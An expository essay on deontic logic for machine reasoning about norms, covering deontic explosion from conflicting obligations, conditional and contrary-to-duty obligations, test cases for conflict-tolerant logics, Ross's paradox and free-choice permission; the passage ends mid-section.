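# Deontic explosion and conditional obligation in machine reasoning about norms

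## What conditional obligations are and how a conflict can make everything obligatory

Deontic logic studies obligation, permission and prohibition, and what follows from statements about them. Medieval philosophers already treated obligation as a relative of necessity and permission as a relative of possibility, as Hilpinen and McNamara recount in the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* (2013), edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright gave the subject its modern, symbolic form in the early 1950s. Computer scientists now also use it when they want a program to work out what a law, a contract or a policy requires. Such a program can go wrong through deontic explosion, in which the logic derives a duty to do anything at all from duties that nobody can fulfil together.

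In *First Experiments with a Flexible Infrastructure for Normative Reasoning*, Benzmüller and Parent (2018) deliberately constructed a small example. They gave several theorem provers (programs that search for proofs) four statements about personal data. Two came from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation: a firm must process personal data lawfully, and if it has processed them unlawfully, it must erase them without delay. The third, a norm that a customer agreement might contain, required the firm to keep the data if the processing was lawful. The fourth stated that the firm had in fact processed some of the data unlawfully. Using standard deontic logic, the textbook system, the provers proved that the firm ought to erase the data, that it ought not to erase them, and then that there was an obligation to kill the boss.

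None of the four statements mentions a boss. Benzmüller and Parent had added the phrase to the program's vocabulary as an unrelated question, and any other unrelated phrase would have worked as well. They then kept the same norms but replaced the logic with one built for conditional obligations. The provers still derived the duty to erase the data, but no longer derived the other two. Since the norms had not changed, the problem was in the original logic.

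### Obligation, permission and context

Let E stand for "the firm erases the record". O(E) means that it is obligatory that the firm erases the record, and P(E) means that the firm may erase it. Most systems define P(E) as "not O(not-E)", so the firm may erase the record exactly when it has no duty to keep it.

Logicians define when statements about obligation and permission are true by considering all the ways things could turn out, called possible situations or possible worlds. Some of these are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory happens in them. On the usual account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) sets out in detail, A is obligatory when it is true in every acceptable situation, and permissible when it is true in at least one.

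Most norms in laws and contracts have a condition. O(A|B) means that A is obligatory given B. If U stands for "the firm has processed the record unlawfully", the duty to erase becomes O(E|U). The condition limits the obligation to situations in which U is true, which are called its context. In 1969, Bengt Hansson proposed an early and influential reading that ranks situations from better to worse. On this reading, O(A|B) is true when A holds in all the best of the situations in which B holds.

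Suppose the situations for the record rank as follows, from best to worst: lawful processing with the record kept, lawful processing with the record erased, unlawful processing with the record erased, unlawful processing with the record kept. In the best situation overall, the firm keeps the record, so O(not-E) holds unconditionally. Among the situations with unlawful processing, the best is the one where the record is erased, so O(E|U) also holds. The two obligations do not conflict because they belong to different contexts. An unconditional obligation is one whose condition is trivially true, so its context includes every situation. On this reading, O(E|U) and the fact U do not together imply O(E). Deriving it requires a separate rule, factual detachment, which a system may or may not contain.

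Other systems don't use a ranking. *Classification and deontic explosion for contrary-to-duty obligations* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2026) studies a family of logics by José Carmo and Andrew Jones, who also devised the logic that Benzmüller and Parent used as a replacement. In these logics, a function lists the propositions that are obligatory in each context, and axioms restrict the list. For instance, the list can't include anything impossible, and whether a proposition appears depends only on which situations in the context make it true. O(A|B) then means that A is obligatory in every context that lies within B and leaves A possible.

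Logicians now agree almost universally, according to the *Deontic Logic* entry, that conditional obligation needs more than O and the ordinary "if … then" of logic. There are two ways to build O(E|U) from these alone, and both fail. The formula "if U, then O(E)" uses a conditional that is true whenever its first part is false. For a firm that has processed everything lawfully, "if U, then it is obligatory to kill the boss" would also be true. The formula "O(if U, then E)" puts the conditional inside the obligation. But the firm has a duty to process data lawfully, O(not-U), and not-U logically entails every conditional that begins with U. The standard rules then let us derive "O(if U, then someone kills the boss)". Roderick Chisholm exposed the difficulty in 1963 with a puzzle about contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when someone has violated another obligation.

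### The rules of standard deontic logic

Standard deontic logic concerns unconditional obligations. It consists of ordinary propositional logic and five principles, in the formulation by the logician Lou Goble that Strasser, Beirlaen and Meheus (2012), in *Tolerating Deontic Conflicts by Adaptively Restricting Inheritance*, adopt:

- Aggregation: from O(A) and O(B), infer O(A and B). If the firm must erase the record and must inform the customer, then it must do both, and a plan that manages only one of them falls short.
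- Inheritance: if A logically entails B, infer O(B) from O(A). A duty to erase the record and its backup brings with it a duty to erase the backup. A program without this rule might know the whole duty and still have no answer to a question about part of it.
- Replacement of equivalents: if A and B are logically equivalent, O(A) holds exactly when O(B) does. What the firm must do should not depend on how a drafter happened to phrase it. This follows from inheritance, but it can survive in systems that give inheritance up.
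- No conflicts: if O(A), then not O(not-A). Given the definition of permission, this amounts to saying that whatever is obligatory is also permissible.
- Necessitation: O(A) holds for every logical truth A. Hardly anyone defends this as a claim about duties. It keeps the system within a well-understood class of modal logics, the logics of necessity and its relatives.

Aggregation and inheritance are often used together. Suppose that the firm must erase the record, and that it must see to it that if it erases the record, it logs the erasure. Aggregation combines these into one duty, whose content entails that the firm logs the erasure. By inheritance, the firm then has a duty to log it. People draw such conclusions without noticing, and a repair that weakens either rule may block them.

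The survey chapter *Deontic Logic*, which has the same title as the encyclopedia entry, calls the word "standard" a misnomer because specialists no longer regard the system as a standard. They still measure other systems against it, and the explosion is easiest to see in it.

### From a conflict to a duty to do anything

Two duties conflict when they apply in the same context. Suppose a tax statute obliges the firm to keep the record, however the firm obtained it, while the data regulation obliges it to erase the record. Let B be any sentence.

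1. O(E). The data regulation supplies this.
2. O(not-E). The tax statute supplies this.
3. O(E and not-E), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation.
4. "E and not-E" logically entails B, by classical logic.
5. O(B), from lines 3 and 4 by inheritance.

Line 4 is the classical principle that everything follows from a contradiction. If E and not-E are both true, then "E or B" is true because E is true. But not-E rules out E, so B must be true.

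Since B was arbitrary, it can be "someone kills the boss" or "nobody kills the boss", so both are obligatory. Every action becomes obligatory and so does its omission, and by the definition of permission nothing is permissible. The picture of acceptable situations gives the same result. In an acceptable situation, the firm would have to both erase and keep the record, which is impossible, so there are no acceptable situations. Any B is then vacuously true in all acceptable situations, because there is none in which B is false.

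The same derivation works for conditional obligations. If aggregation and inheritance apply to obligations that share a condition, then O(E|U) and O(not-E|U) together imply O(B|U) for every B. Everything becomes obligatory in the context of unlawful processing, but this doesn't spread to other contexts unless a further rule carries obligations from one context to another.

The decisive step is line 3, which replaces the two conflicting duties in lines 1 and 2, which a firm can really have, with a single duty to bring about something impossible. Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2021), in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, argue that the two cases deserve different treatment. One can reject a duty to do the impossible on conceptual grounds, as self-defeating. But two conflicting duties may both be in force for contingent reasons, such as a pair of careless promises,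 or ethics requiring one thing and the law another. Standard deontic logic cannot distinguish the two cases because each follows from the other. Aggregation derives the impossible duty from the conflicting ones, and inheritance derives the conflicting duties from the impossible one.

A conflict need not have the form O(E) and O(not-E). Goble, who wrote the same handbook's chapter on conflicts between norms, gives the general version. It applies to any number of duties that cannot all be fulfilled together, given a form of inheritance that extends a duty to whatever it makes unavoidable. Repeated aggregation combines the duties into one impossible duty, and everything becomes obligatory as before. For example, the firm might have to keep a record, keep it nowhere except in its European data centre, and shut that data centre down. It can fulfil any two of these duties, but not all three. Some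 logics block the full explosion but still allow a partial one, in which, for example, every consistent B becomes obligatory.

### Why the no-conflict axiom makes matters worse

The derivation above never used the principle that obligations do not conflict. Adding that principle as an axiom turns a conflict between obligations into an ordinary contradiction. From O(E) the axiom yields "not O(not-E)", while the tax statute supplies O(not-E). The program now holds a statement and its negation, and classical logic lets it infer any sentence, including sentences that are not about duties. It can prove both that the firm processed the record lawfully and that it did not. Without the axiom, every duty still follows, but the program's beliefs about what has happened can remain consistent.

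If a designer removed aggregation and inheritance but kept the no-conflict axiom, the two duties would still contradict each other. Removing only the axiom does not help either, because lines 1 to 5 still follow without it. In 1962, E. J. Lemmon proposed giving up the principle that "ought" implies "can" while keeping aggregation and inheritance, which in effect gives up the no-conflict axiom too. Goble shows that conflicts are consistent in the resulting system, but that a conflict still makes everything obligatory. To tolerate conflicts, a logic must therefore at least remove or restrict the axiom and block the derivation from line 1 to line 5.

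### Whether obligations can really conflict

Norms can conflict because they come from many sources that nobody coordinates. Strasser and colleagues point out that obligations may stem from different moral systems and institutions, each with its own code. A single person can also create a conflict, for instance by promising Jones a meeting and promising Smith not to meet Jones. A simpler precaution would be for a program to reject incoming norms that clash, but the person would still be bound by whichever promise it rejected.

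Checking only the norms also misses many conflicts. Goble begins with the example of Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on Friday afternoon but also ought to attend an important committee meeting then. The promise and the committee's rules are compatible in themselves, and they conflict here only because the circus and the meeting are on the same afternoon.

An old view holds instead that genuine conflicts do not exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for them, and philosophers began to challenge this assumption only in the last sixty years or so. Goble sets out two short proofs that seem to support the view. In the first, Ada ought to go to the circus and ought to attend the meeting, so by aggregation she ought to do both. If "ought" implies "can",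 then she can do both, which is false. In the second, Ada ought to go to the circus, and going makes missing the meeting unavoidable, so by the stronger form of inheritance she ought to miss the meeting. The no-conflict axiom rules this out, since she also ought to attend it.

Both proofs are valid. They show that Ada's two duties and all these principles cannot all be true, but they do not show which to give up. Someone who is more confident of the two duties can conclude instead that either aggregation or "ought implies can" needs revision, and that either inheritance or the no-conflict axiom does too.

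Those who deny that obligations conflict must still explain why cases like Ada's are so common. One suggestion is that "ought" is ambiguous, with the tax statute creating one kind of obligation and the data regulation another. A careful notation would then use a different operator for each, and no contradiction would arise. The serious drawback is that we could no longer combine obligations from different sources. Suppose that the law obliges the firm to erase or anonymise the record, and that its contract forbids anonymising. The firm ought to erase the record, yet neither the law nor the contract requires this by itself. Goble makes this objection with an example of John Horty's about military service, and concludes that guidance for action needs a common "ought" that draws on all the sources, but obligations can conflict under that "ought" too.

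A better reply goes back to Ross, who distinguished prima facie obligations, which hold unless something outweighs them, from all-things-considered obligations, which hold once everything has been weighed. Someone who has promised to meet a friend about something trivial and then comes upon the victims of a serious accident has a prima facie duty to keep the promise and a weightier one to help. All things considered, the person's only duty is to help, so there is no conflict. On this view, standard deontic logic covers only all-things-considered obligations.

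This works when one duty outweighs the other, but sometimes neither does. Ruth Barcan Marcus described an agent who can save either of two twins but not both, with no reason to favour one over the other. Jean-Paul Sartre told of a student torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, two claims that seem too different to compare. If neither prima facie duty outweighs the other, the agent seems to have no final duty at all, and so to be free to save neither twin. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, avoids this result by holding that in an insoluble conflict the agent's only all-things-considered obligation is to satisfy one or the other of the competing duties, so the agent must save one of the twins but may choose which. Those who believe in real dilemmas object that guilt seems fitting whichever twin the agent saves, which would be odd if the agent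 had done everything duty required.

This dispute matters less than it might seem for someone building a reasoner. Brink may well be right about final obligations, but statutes, contracts and promises reach a program as prima facie duties, which both sides agree can conflict. To compute what the firm must do in the end, a system has to take in the conflicting duties and reason with them before it has settled which prevails.

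### Why a machine is more exposed than a person

People given contradictory instructions do not conclude that they must kill the boss. To most people, inferring an arbitrary statement from a contradiction "does not seem like reasoning", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* puts it. A classical theorem prover does not block this inference. It applies its rules wherever they fit, and it does so quickly. In a later case study on the data regulation, in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019), a prover derived a contradiction within a few milliseconds.

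The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* notes that large stores of information are also normally inconsistent, because of data-entry mistakes and disagreements between sources. After an explosion, every query about duties gets the answer yes. Nothing distinguishes the correct answer, that the firm must erase the record, from the others, and only someone who also asks the opposite question will discover the problem. A reader would notice a duty to kill the boss but might miss a duty to send the record to the regulator, and if the program acts on its own conclusions, there may be no reader.

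## Setting tests for what should and should not follow

It is safer to write down what the system must not conclude and what it must still conclude before choosing a logic, and then to test every candidate on the same cases. Anyone who picks a logic first will tend to judge it by the example that made it attractive.

In Gabbay and colleagues' handbook, Goble judges logics by three requirements. Stating a conflict must not produce a contradiction. The conflict must not cause deontic explosion "or anything like it". The logic must also account for several everyday arguments about duty that look valid. A logic with no rules of inference would meet the first two requirements, so the difficulty is in meeting all three.

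### Results that must not follow

Suppose again that the firm must erase a record and must not erase it, written O(E) and O(not-E). Let B be an unrelated sentence, such as "the firm paints its lobby green". The conflict should not entail any of the results below, which are listed from most to least drastic.

- O(B) for every B. This is the full explosion derived earlier.
- O(B) for every consistent B. The firm escapes only duties to do what is logically impossible. It must still paint the lobby green, and it must also not paint it green.
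- O(B) for every permitted B. Whatever the firm may do, it must do.
- "O(B) or O(not-B)" for every B. The firm has a duty to paint the lobby green or a duty not to, although the logic doesn't settle which. Nothing remains up to the firm.
- "O(B) or O(not-B)" for every B, once the norms also include an unrelated duty that nothing conflicts with, such as a duty to file annual accounts. Some logics apply their rules only to unconflicted duties, so an explosion might appear only when such a duty is present.

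These results are best described in words, because the literature uses labels inconsistently. *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* (Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte, 2010) uses "DEX-2" for the result about permitted B. Strasser and colleagues use it for "O(B) or O(not-B)", and Goble's handbook chapter uses it to mean O(E and B) for every B.

Under the usual definition of permission, the first two of these uses are equivalent. "If B is permitted, then B is obligatory" means "if not O(not-B), then O(B)", which in classical logic is equivalent to "O(not-B) or O(B)". The two uses differ only in a system that treats permission as more than the absence of a contrary duty.

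In Goble's version, the firm must both erase the record and paint the lobby. In a logic without inheritance, a separate duty to paint the lobby need not follow, and Goble leaves open whether deriving the combined duty is bad enough to disqualify a logic. It surely is for a program that acts on its conclusions, since the program cannot fulfil the combined duty without painting the lobby.

A tester can add a phrase B that occurs in none of the norms, as Benzmüller and Parent did with the boss, and ask what follows about it. The tester has to ask whether the whole disjunction "O(B) or O(not-B)" follows, because it can be provable even when neither O(B) nor O(not-B) is.

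Many logics are monotonic, which means that adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A monotonic logic that passes the last test on the list also passes all the others. If every consistent B were obligatory, then for any B at least one of B and not-B would be obligatory, and this would still be true after the duty to file accounts was added. Logics that can withdraw conclusions must be checked against each test separately.

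Systems with conditional obligations also need a test for what Kjos-Hanssen calls conditional explosion, which requires only a single duty and its violation, not a conflict between duties. Suppose a firm has a duty to process data lawfully but has processed them unlawfully. Erasing the data and keeping them are each compatible with that violation, so under conditional explosion both are obligatory in that context. Unrelated acts that are compatible with the violation, such as painting the lobby, are obligatory too. Kjos-Hanssen proves that conditional explosion follows from four of the five axioms that Carmo and Jones proposed in 1997, so even a logic designed for violated duties can fail the test.

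### Results that must follow

The standard example of an inference worth keeping is John Horty's case about military service. Goble calls the man Smith. Under the law, Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service. According to his conscience or religion, he ought not to fight. It seems to follow that Smith ought to perform alternative service.

1. O(fight or serve). The law supplies this.
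2. O(not fight). Smith's conscience supplies this.
3. O(serve and not fight), from lines 1 and 2 by aggregation and replacement of equivalents.
4. O(serve), from line 3 by inheritance.

The program needs to derive line 4, Smith's duty to serve, because other norms may depend on that duty. Suppose that anyone who ought to perform alternative service ought to enrol in a training course. Without line 4, the program cannot conclude that Smith ought to enrol, even though he will end up serving if he obeys both norms.

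Goble adds cases that are harder for a logic to handle. In one, Jones ought to tell a joke and sing a song, so Jones ought to tell a joke. This inference needs only inheritance, but several repairs that restrict inheritance block it. In a harder case, Roberts ought by law to pay federal taxes and register for national service, but by his convictions he ought not to pay the taxes and ought to volunteer to help the homeless. The two norms conflict over the taxes, but it still seems that Roberts ought to register and ought to volunteer. A logic that sets aside every norm involved in a conflict would lose both duties, although nobody disputes either.

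These expectations can be disputed. *Deontic modality based on preference* (2014) develops a logic in which the patterns behind the Smith and Jones cases both fail, however one weights the preferences, and counts this as a merit. Goble offers the cases as standards for comparing logics and does not argue that everyone must accept them. A builder may therefore drop a case, but should do so before testing and for a reason that comes from the norms at hand. The Smith inference is hard to give up for statutes and contracts. The firm that had to erase or anonymise its record, under a contract that forbade anonymising, needed the same pattern to conclude that it ought to erase the record.

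### Why passing one test endangers another

An obvious way to keep the Smith inference without a full explosion is to allow aggregation only when the combined duty is possible to fulfil. This lets us join "fight or serve" with "not fight", but not "erase" with "not erase". Bas van Fraassen ran into difficulty with this idea in 1973. *Two-Phase Deontic Logic* (van der Torre and Tan, 2000) illustrates the difficulty with two commands, "Honour your father or your mother" and "Do not honour your mother". These should yield a duty to honour one's father, but the same rules also derive that duty from a plain conflict, as the right-hand column shows with the firm's conflict.

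| Step | Wanted derivation | Unwanted derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Norms given | O(father or mother), O(not mother) | O(erase), O(not erase) |
| Inheritance | not needed | O(father or erase), from O(erase) |
| Aggregation, if jointly possible | O(father and not mother) | O(father and not erase) |
| Inheritance | O(father) | O(father) |

The restriction on aggregation doesn't block the derivation in the right-hand column, because it is possible to honour one's father while keeping the record. The same derivation works for any consistent sentence B. Every such B is compatible with erasing the record or with not erasing it, and the derivation can start from either of the conflicting obligations. It therefore yields O(B) for every consistent B, which is the second result on the forbidden list.

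The two derivations have the same form from the aggregation step onwards and differ only in where the "or" came from. In the wanted case, somebody issued a norm that offered a choice. In the unwanted case, the choice is a by-product of inheritance, which weakened "erase" to "father or erase" and so allowed the opposing duty to cancel the "erase" part. Van Fraassen asked whether a logic of ought-statements alone could reflect this difference, or whether one would also need a language for describing the commands themselves.

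There is an even shorter route to the explosion. Suppose that we adopt the Smith pattern as a general rule: from O(A or B) and O(not-A), infer O(B). Then O(E) gives O(E or B) by inheritance, and with O(not-E) the rule gives O(B). This uses four things:

- inheritance from a duty to an "or" statement that contains it;
- the Smith pattern, for all sentences;
- the freedom to use a conclusion as a premise in a later step;
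- monotonicity, so that the presence of O(not-E) does not cancel the step from O(E) to O(E or B).

Any logic that avoids explosion has to give up or restrict at least one of these. Identifying which one shows where a new logic's drawbacks will appear, even if it reportedly passes every test.

Meheus and colleagues offer a case that tests both sides at once. Johnson has three duties:

- to pay taxes and either fight or perform alternative service;
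- neither to pay taxes nor to fight;
- to pay taxes or donate to charity.

In this test, the logic should conclude that Johnson ought to serve but not that he ought to donate, although both conclusions would fit the Smith pattern. The cases differ because nothing requires Johnson to fight, whereas one norm requires him to pay taxes and another forbids it. The duty not to pay is therefore too doubtful to rule out paying taxes as a way to satisfy "pay taxes or donate".

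A builder may not share this intuition. Suppose a method treats each norm as an indivisible unit and joins only compatible units. "Neither pay nor fight" is compatible with "pay or donate", so the method concludes that Johnson ought to donate. But "neither pay nor fight" is incompatible with Johnson's first duty, so the method doesn't conclude that he ought to serve. These answers are the reverse of those that Meheus and colleagues want. Even someone unsure of the right answer can therefore use the case to test whether a system looks for conflicts between whole norms or between their parts.

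### Conflicts that a check of pairs would miss

Tests that use only O(E) and O(not-E) are too easy. In an example from Meheus and colleagues, Bob has separately promised his friends John and Peter an invitation to his birthday party. John and Peter quarrel, so Bob has also promised his girlfriend not to invite them both. He can keep any two of these promises, but not all three.

Bob has a duty to invite John and a duty to invite Peter, but he has promised his girlfriend not to invite both. No two of these norms conflict, so a program that compares norms in pairs misses the problem. A logic with aggregation combines the two duties into a duty to invite both, which contradicts the promise. Restricting aggregation to jointly possible duties does not help, because Bob can invite both friends. Strasser and colleagues question whether a logic should combine duties at all when doing so creates a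 further conflict. Either way, each forbidden result should be tested again with Bob's promises in place of the firm's conflict.

Permissions can also conflict with prohibitions. Meheus and colleagues give the example of Yilmaz, whose religion forbids alcohol while the law of his country permits it. Under the usual definition of permission, writing both norms with the same operator produces a contradiction. A system that represents such cases therefore needs more than one operator or a different definition of permission.

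It also matters whether the system reports the conflicts it tolerates. Robaldo and Pozzato (2024), in *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web*, imagine a building with a fire inside and a sandstorm outside, where one norm requires people to leave and another requires them to stay. They object that in almost all the logics Goble surveys, such a conflict looks like any other consistent set of statements, so a legislator who could remove it would not be alerted to it.

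The system should also report conflicts that depend on the facts, like Ada's. In another example from Robaldo and Pozzato, drivers must pay £3 at the parking meter, the meter in the Swansea district of Sketty accepts only cash, and a new law prohibits paying in cash. They want the system to report this conflict because nobody should punish a driver for breaking one of two rules when it was impossible to obey both. For Bob, a useful report would list all three promises, since giving up any one would end the conflict.

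### Agreement with standard deontic logic

A logic might pass all of the individual cases and still lose some ordinary inference that nobody thought to test. Two general criteria address this by using standard deontic logic as a benchmark.

The first test is Goble's, as Strasser and colleagues report it. Adding the axiom that obligations never conflict to a conflict-tolerant logic should restore standard deontic logic. If it does, the designer has removed only what depends on that axiom. The test is not trivial, since one of Goble's own logics fails it. But it applies to the logic with the axiom added, and the axiom is absent in use. Without it, the logic may be too weak to derive Smith's duty to serve, even though Smith's norms do not conflict.

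Strasser and colleagues therefore propose a stronger criterion. Whenever a set of premises is consistent in standard deontic logic, the conflict-tolerant logic should draw exactly the same conclusions from it as standard deontic logic, without the user adding premises. Their target is Goble's logics with permitted inheritance, which infer a weaker duty from a stronger one only when the premises establish that the stronger one is unconflicted. The user often has to supply that information by hand. In a large set of norms, working out which duties are unconflicted requires the reasoning that the program was meant to do, and a wrong guess produces a contradiction.

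A monotonic logic with a classical base cannot both tolerate conflicts and meet the stronger criterion. To meet the criterion, it must derive "not O(not-E)" from O(E) alone, as standard deontic logic does. Because it is monotonic, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when O(not-E) is added, and the two contradict each other.

That ability has a drawback if a further norm says that Smith ought not to perform alternative service. Goble shows that the adaptive logics in his chapter then withdraw the conclusion that Smith ought to serve, and he sees no reason why they should. In his view, Smith now also has conflicting duties about alternative service. The difference is substantial for a program that advises people, because it would report a dilemma on Goble's view but only that Smith ought not to serve under the adaptive logics. The test suite should include this case, with whichever answer the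 builder decides is correct.

The benchmark logic also needs to be chosen with care. Standard deontic logic gave absurd results for the data-protection norms, where one duty applied only after the firm had violated another. Requiring agreement with standard deontic logic would bring those results back wherever the premises are consistent in that logic. Strasser and colleagues note that any preferred logic can serve as the benchmark for premises without conflicts, and a builder who needs conditional duties should replace standard deontic logic with another.

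Goble scored 21 systems on consistency, explosion and the everyday arguments, and six passed every test. He counted some of those passes generously, and two of the six still lacked an account of what their formulas mean. The table below extends his tests with the cases above. B is always an unrelated sentence, and C is the duty to file accounts, which conflicts with no other duty.

| Test | Given | The logic passes if |
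|---|---|---|
| Consistency | O(E), O(not-E) | no contradiction follows |
| Full explosion | O(E), O(not-E) | O(B) does not follow for every B |
| Consistent sentences | O(E), O(not-E) | O(B) does not follow for every consistent B |
| Permitted sentences | O(E), O(not-E), P(B) | O(B) does not follow |
| Nothing left open | O(E), O(not-E) | "O(B) or O(not-B)" does not follow |
| Nothing left open, with an unconflicted duty | O(E), O(not-E), O(C), not O(not-C) | "O(B) or O(not-B)" does not follow |
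| Three-way conflict | Bob's three promises | it passes all the tests above with these promises as the conflict |
| Conditional explosion | a duty to process lawfully; the context of unlawful processing | some sentence compatible with the violation is not obligatory in that context |
| Smith | O(fight or serve), O(not fight) | O(serve) follows |
| Smith, extended | the same, with O(not serve) | the result matches the builder's prior decision |
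| Jones | O(joke and song) | O(joke) follows |
| Roberts | O(pay and register), O(not pay and volunteer) | O(register) and O(volunteer) follow |
| Johnson | his three duties | O(serve) follows and O(donate) does not, unless the builder has decided otherwise |
| Reporting | any conflict, including one that depends on facts | the system lists the norms involved |
| Goble's criterion | the logic with the no-conflict axiom added | it is equivalent to standard deontic logic |
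| Stronger criterion | any premises consistent in the benchmark logic | it draws the same conclusions as the benchmark, with no premises added by hand |

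## Writing down duties that contain "or" and "and"

The unwanted duties so far came from a conflict or a violation. A single duty that everybody obeys can also have consequences its author never intended, either because its content contains "and" or because the logic adds an "or". The fault may then lie in how the norm was translated into symbols, and changing the logic may only move the problem elsewhere.

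### Ross's paradox

Commands are neither true nor false, so it isn't obvious how one command could follow from another. Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* describes a method that Dubislav and Jørgensen proposed in 1938. The method replaces a command with the sentence that describes its fulfilment, derives another sentence from that one by ordinary logic, and turns the result back into a command. In 1941 Alf Ross applied this method to "Post the letter!" The sentence "you post the letter" entails "you post the letter or you burn it", so the method yields "Post the letter or burn it!", which one can obey by burning the letter.

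Standard deontic logic has the same feature. Since A entails "A or B", we can use inheritance to derive O(A or B) from O(A) for any B. The explosion from O(E) and O(not-E) also uses this step, but here it requires only one duty.

Many logicians consider the result harmless. Deriving O(post or burn) does not remove O(post), so anyone who burns the letter still violates a duty. Hansen finds a clear basis for this defence if O(A) means that A is necessary for satisfying all of some authority's demands. If you can't satisfy the demands without posting the letter, you can't satisfy them without posting or burning it either. On this reading, O(post or burn) does not imply that burning is enough. Georg Henrik von Wright first called the inference odd and later "not in the least paradoxical".

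*Deontic modality based on preference* gives a case for the inference and a case against it. The inference is tempting if we read "or" as "at least one of the following". It is less convincing when it goes from "you ought to contribute to the Red Cross" to "you ought to contribute to the Red Cross or pinch the cat", because pinching the cat doesn't seem to meet any moral requirement.

The defence assumes that whoever acts on the derived duty also knows the original one, but a program may not have access to it. For example, one component might derive duties and pass them one at a time to a planner, which looks for the easiest way to fulfil each. If the planner receives only "post the letter or burn it", it may well burn the letter. Similarly, if a firm has a duty to erase a record but sells it, a compliance report could credit the firm with fulfilling the derived duty to erase or sell it.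 As Hansen notes, even the worst behaviour satisfies infinitely many derived commands, so these seem poorly suited to guiding behaviour.

*A semantics for obligations* (2008) adds to the example a second, independent duty to water the plants. By inheritance, the duty to post the letter implies a duty to post the letter or not water the plants, which the paper calls "obvious nonsense". By contrast, a duty to call an ambulance or give first aid after an accident is reasonable. The necessary-condition defence still works for the plants example, but only if the program checks every plan against all the duties together.

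Banning the inference altogether is a problem because we rely on it to apply general prohibitions to particular cases. In Hansen's example, a general ban on stealing implies a ban on stealing while being a reader of Proust. In symbols, O(not-S) implies O(not-(S and R)). The second formula is equivalent to O(not-S or not-R), so the step is Ross's inference with a different added alternative. A program that rejected every such step might contain the rule that the firm must not disclose a record, yet be unable to derive that the firm must not disclose it on a Tuesday.

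### Permissions that offer a choice

The problems with permissions start with an inference that almost everyone accepts. Someone who hears "You may have cake or fruit" concludes that cake and fruit are each allowed. This inference, from P(A or B) to both P(A) and P(B), is called free-choice permission.

Standard deontic logic does not support the inference from P(A or B) to both P(A) and P(B). P(A or B) means that at least one acceptable situation contains A or B, and every such situation might contain only B. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) classifies the inference as formally invalid but intuitively acceptable, and finds no consensus on how to explain it. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests language models on patterns that include this inference and Ross's paradox.

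If we add free choice, the rule that P(A or B) gives both P(A) and P(B), to standard deontic logic, any one permission implies permission to do anything. This happens because standard deontic logic already lets us weaken permissions, so that if A entails B, then P(A) gives P(B). Suppose the firm may keep a record. By weakening, it may keep the record or sell it, and by free choice, it may sell it.

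1. P(keep). This is the given permission.
2. P(keep or sell), from line 1 by weakening.
3. P(sell), from line 2 by free choice.

"Sell" could stand for any act, so if anything is permitted, everything is. Under the usual definition of permission, a norm that forbids selling then produces a contradiction. Adding free choice to standard deontic logic makes it inconsistent even without such a norm, because the logic already counts every logical truth as obligatory and hence as permitted.

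This sort of result can still follow if we give up the weakening of permissions. "Keep" is logically equivalent to "keep and sell, or keep and not sell". If we may replace a sentence with an equivalent one, we can rewrite P(keep) as P((keep and sell) or (keep and not sell)), and free choice then yields P(keep and sell). Every permission to do something would include permission to do it together with anything else.

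A norm can also contain a bad alternative from the start. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives an example in which one may work or relax or not pay the bill, but one ought to pay the bill. Free choice would then permit not paying. A guarded rule avoids this by inferring permission for an alternative only if no duty forbids it, so it permits working and relaxing but does not permit leaving the bill unpaid.

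*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) formulates the guard using two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if there is no duty to refrain from it. Strong permission requires more, such as a norm that explicitly permits the act. The guarded rule derives a strong permission for one alternative only when that alternative is also weakly permitted.

The guard alone is not enough. If strong permissions can be weakened, the permission to keep the record still implies a permission to keep it or repaint the lobby. Free choice then yields a permission to repaint the lobby, which the guard allows because nothing forbids repainting. Every act the norms don't address would then count as explicitly authorised. A builder who needs to distinguish authorised acts from merely unregulated ones should apply free choice only to an "or" that the norm itself contains.

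Free choice also helps to explain why Ross's inference sounds bad. "You must post the letter or burn it" suggests that you may do either, but burning the letter was never permitted. Fusco (2015), in *Deontic Modality and the Semantics of Choice*, proposes a single solution to both puzzles. The solution starts from cases in which what an agent ought to do depends on what the agent actually does, and combines them with a new account of the meaning of "or".

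### Duties that come as a package

A surgeon has a duty to anaesthetise the patient and cut. By inheritance, the surgeon has a duty to cut. Standard deontic logic still implies that duty if the anaesthetic has run out, and a program that relied on the logic might tell the surgeon to cut without anaesthetic.

The inference has the same form as the one worth keeping about Jones, who ought to tell a joke and sing a song. But the joke is worth telling without the song, whereas cutting without anaesthetic is worse than doing nothing. The formula O(A and B) doesn't represent this difference.

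Hansen discusses a milder case from Ota Weinberger, in which someone ought to leave the window closed and play the piano. It doesn't seem to follow that this person ought to play the piano, since playing with the window open might be forbidden. Hansen again appeals to the necessary-condition reading, on which playing is necessary but not sufficient for satisfying the norm.

This defence protects a program less here than it did against Ross's paradox. In the letter example, the original duty still ruled out burning. Without anaesthetic, every option violates the surgeon's original duty, so the program can no longer use that duty to tell good options from bad ones. Refraining also violates the derived duty to cut, so a planner that minimises the number of violated duties would choose to cut.

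Conditional obligations can express what the hospital meant. On the ranking account of obligation, O(cut) is true because the surgeon cuts in the best situation overall. But if nobody cuts in the best situation without anaesthetic, then O(not cut | no anaesthetic) is also true. The surgeon gets the right instruction as long as the system doesn't apply the unconditional duty to cut when there is no anaesthetic.

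### Two sets of parents and two weddings

John Horty devised a case that shows how much the notation matters. You ought to visit your own parents during the holidays and notify them, and you ought to visit your spouse's parents and notify them. The two couples live too far apart for you to visit both. V1 and N1 stand for visiting and notifying your own parents, and V2 and N2 stand for visiting and notifying your spouse's.

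The obvious translation uses "and":

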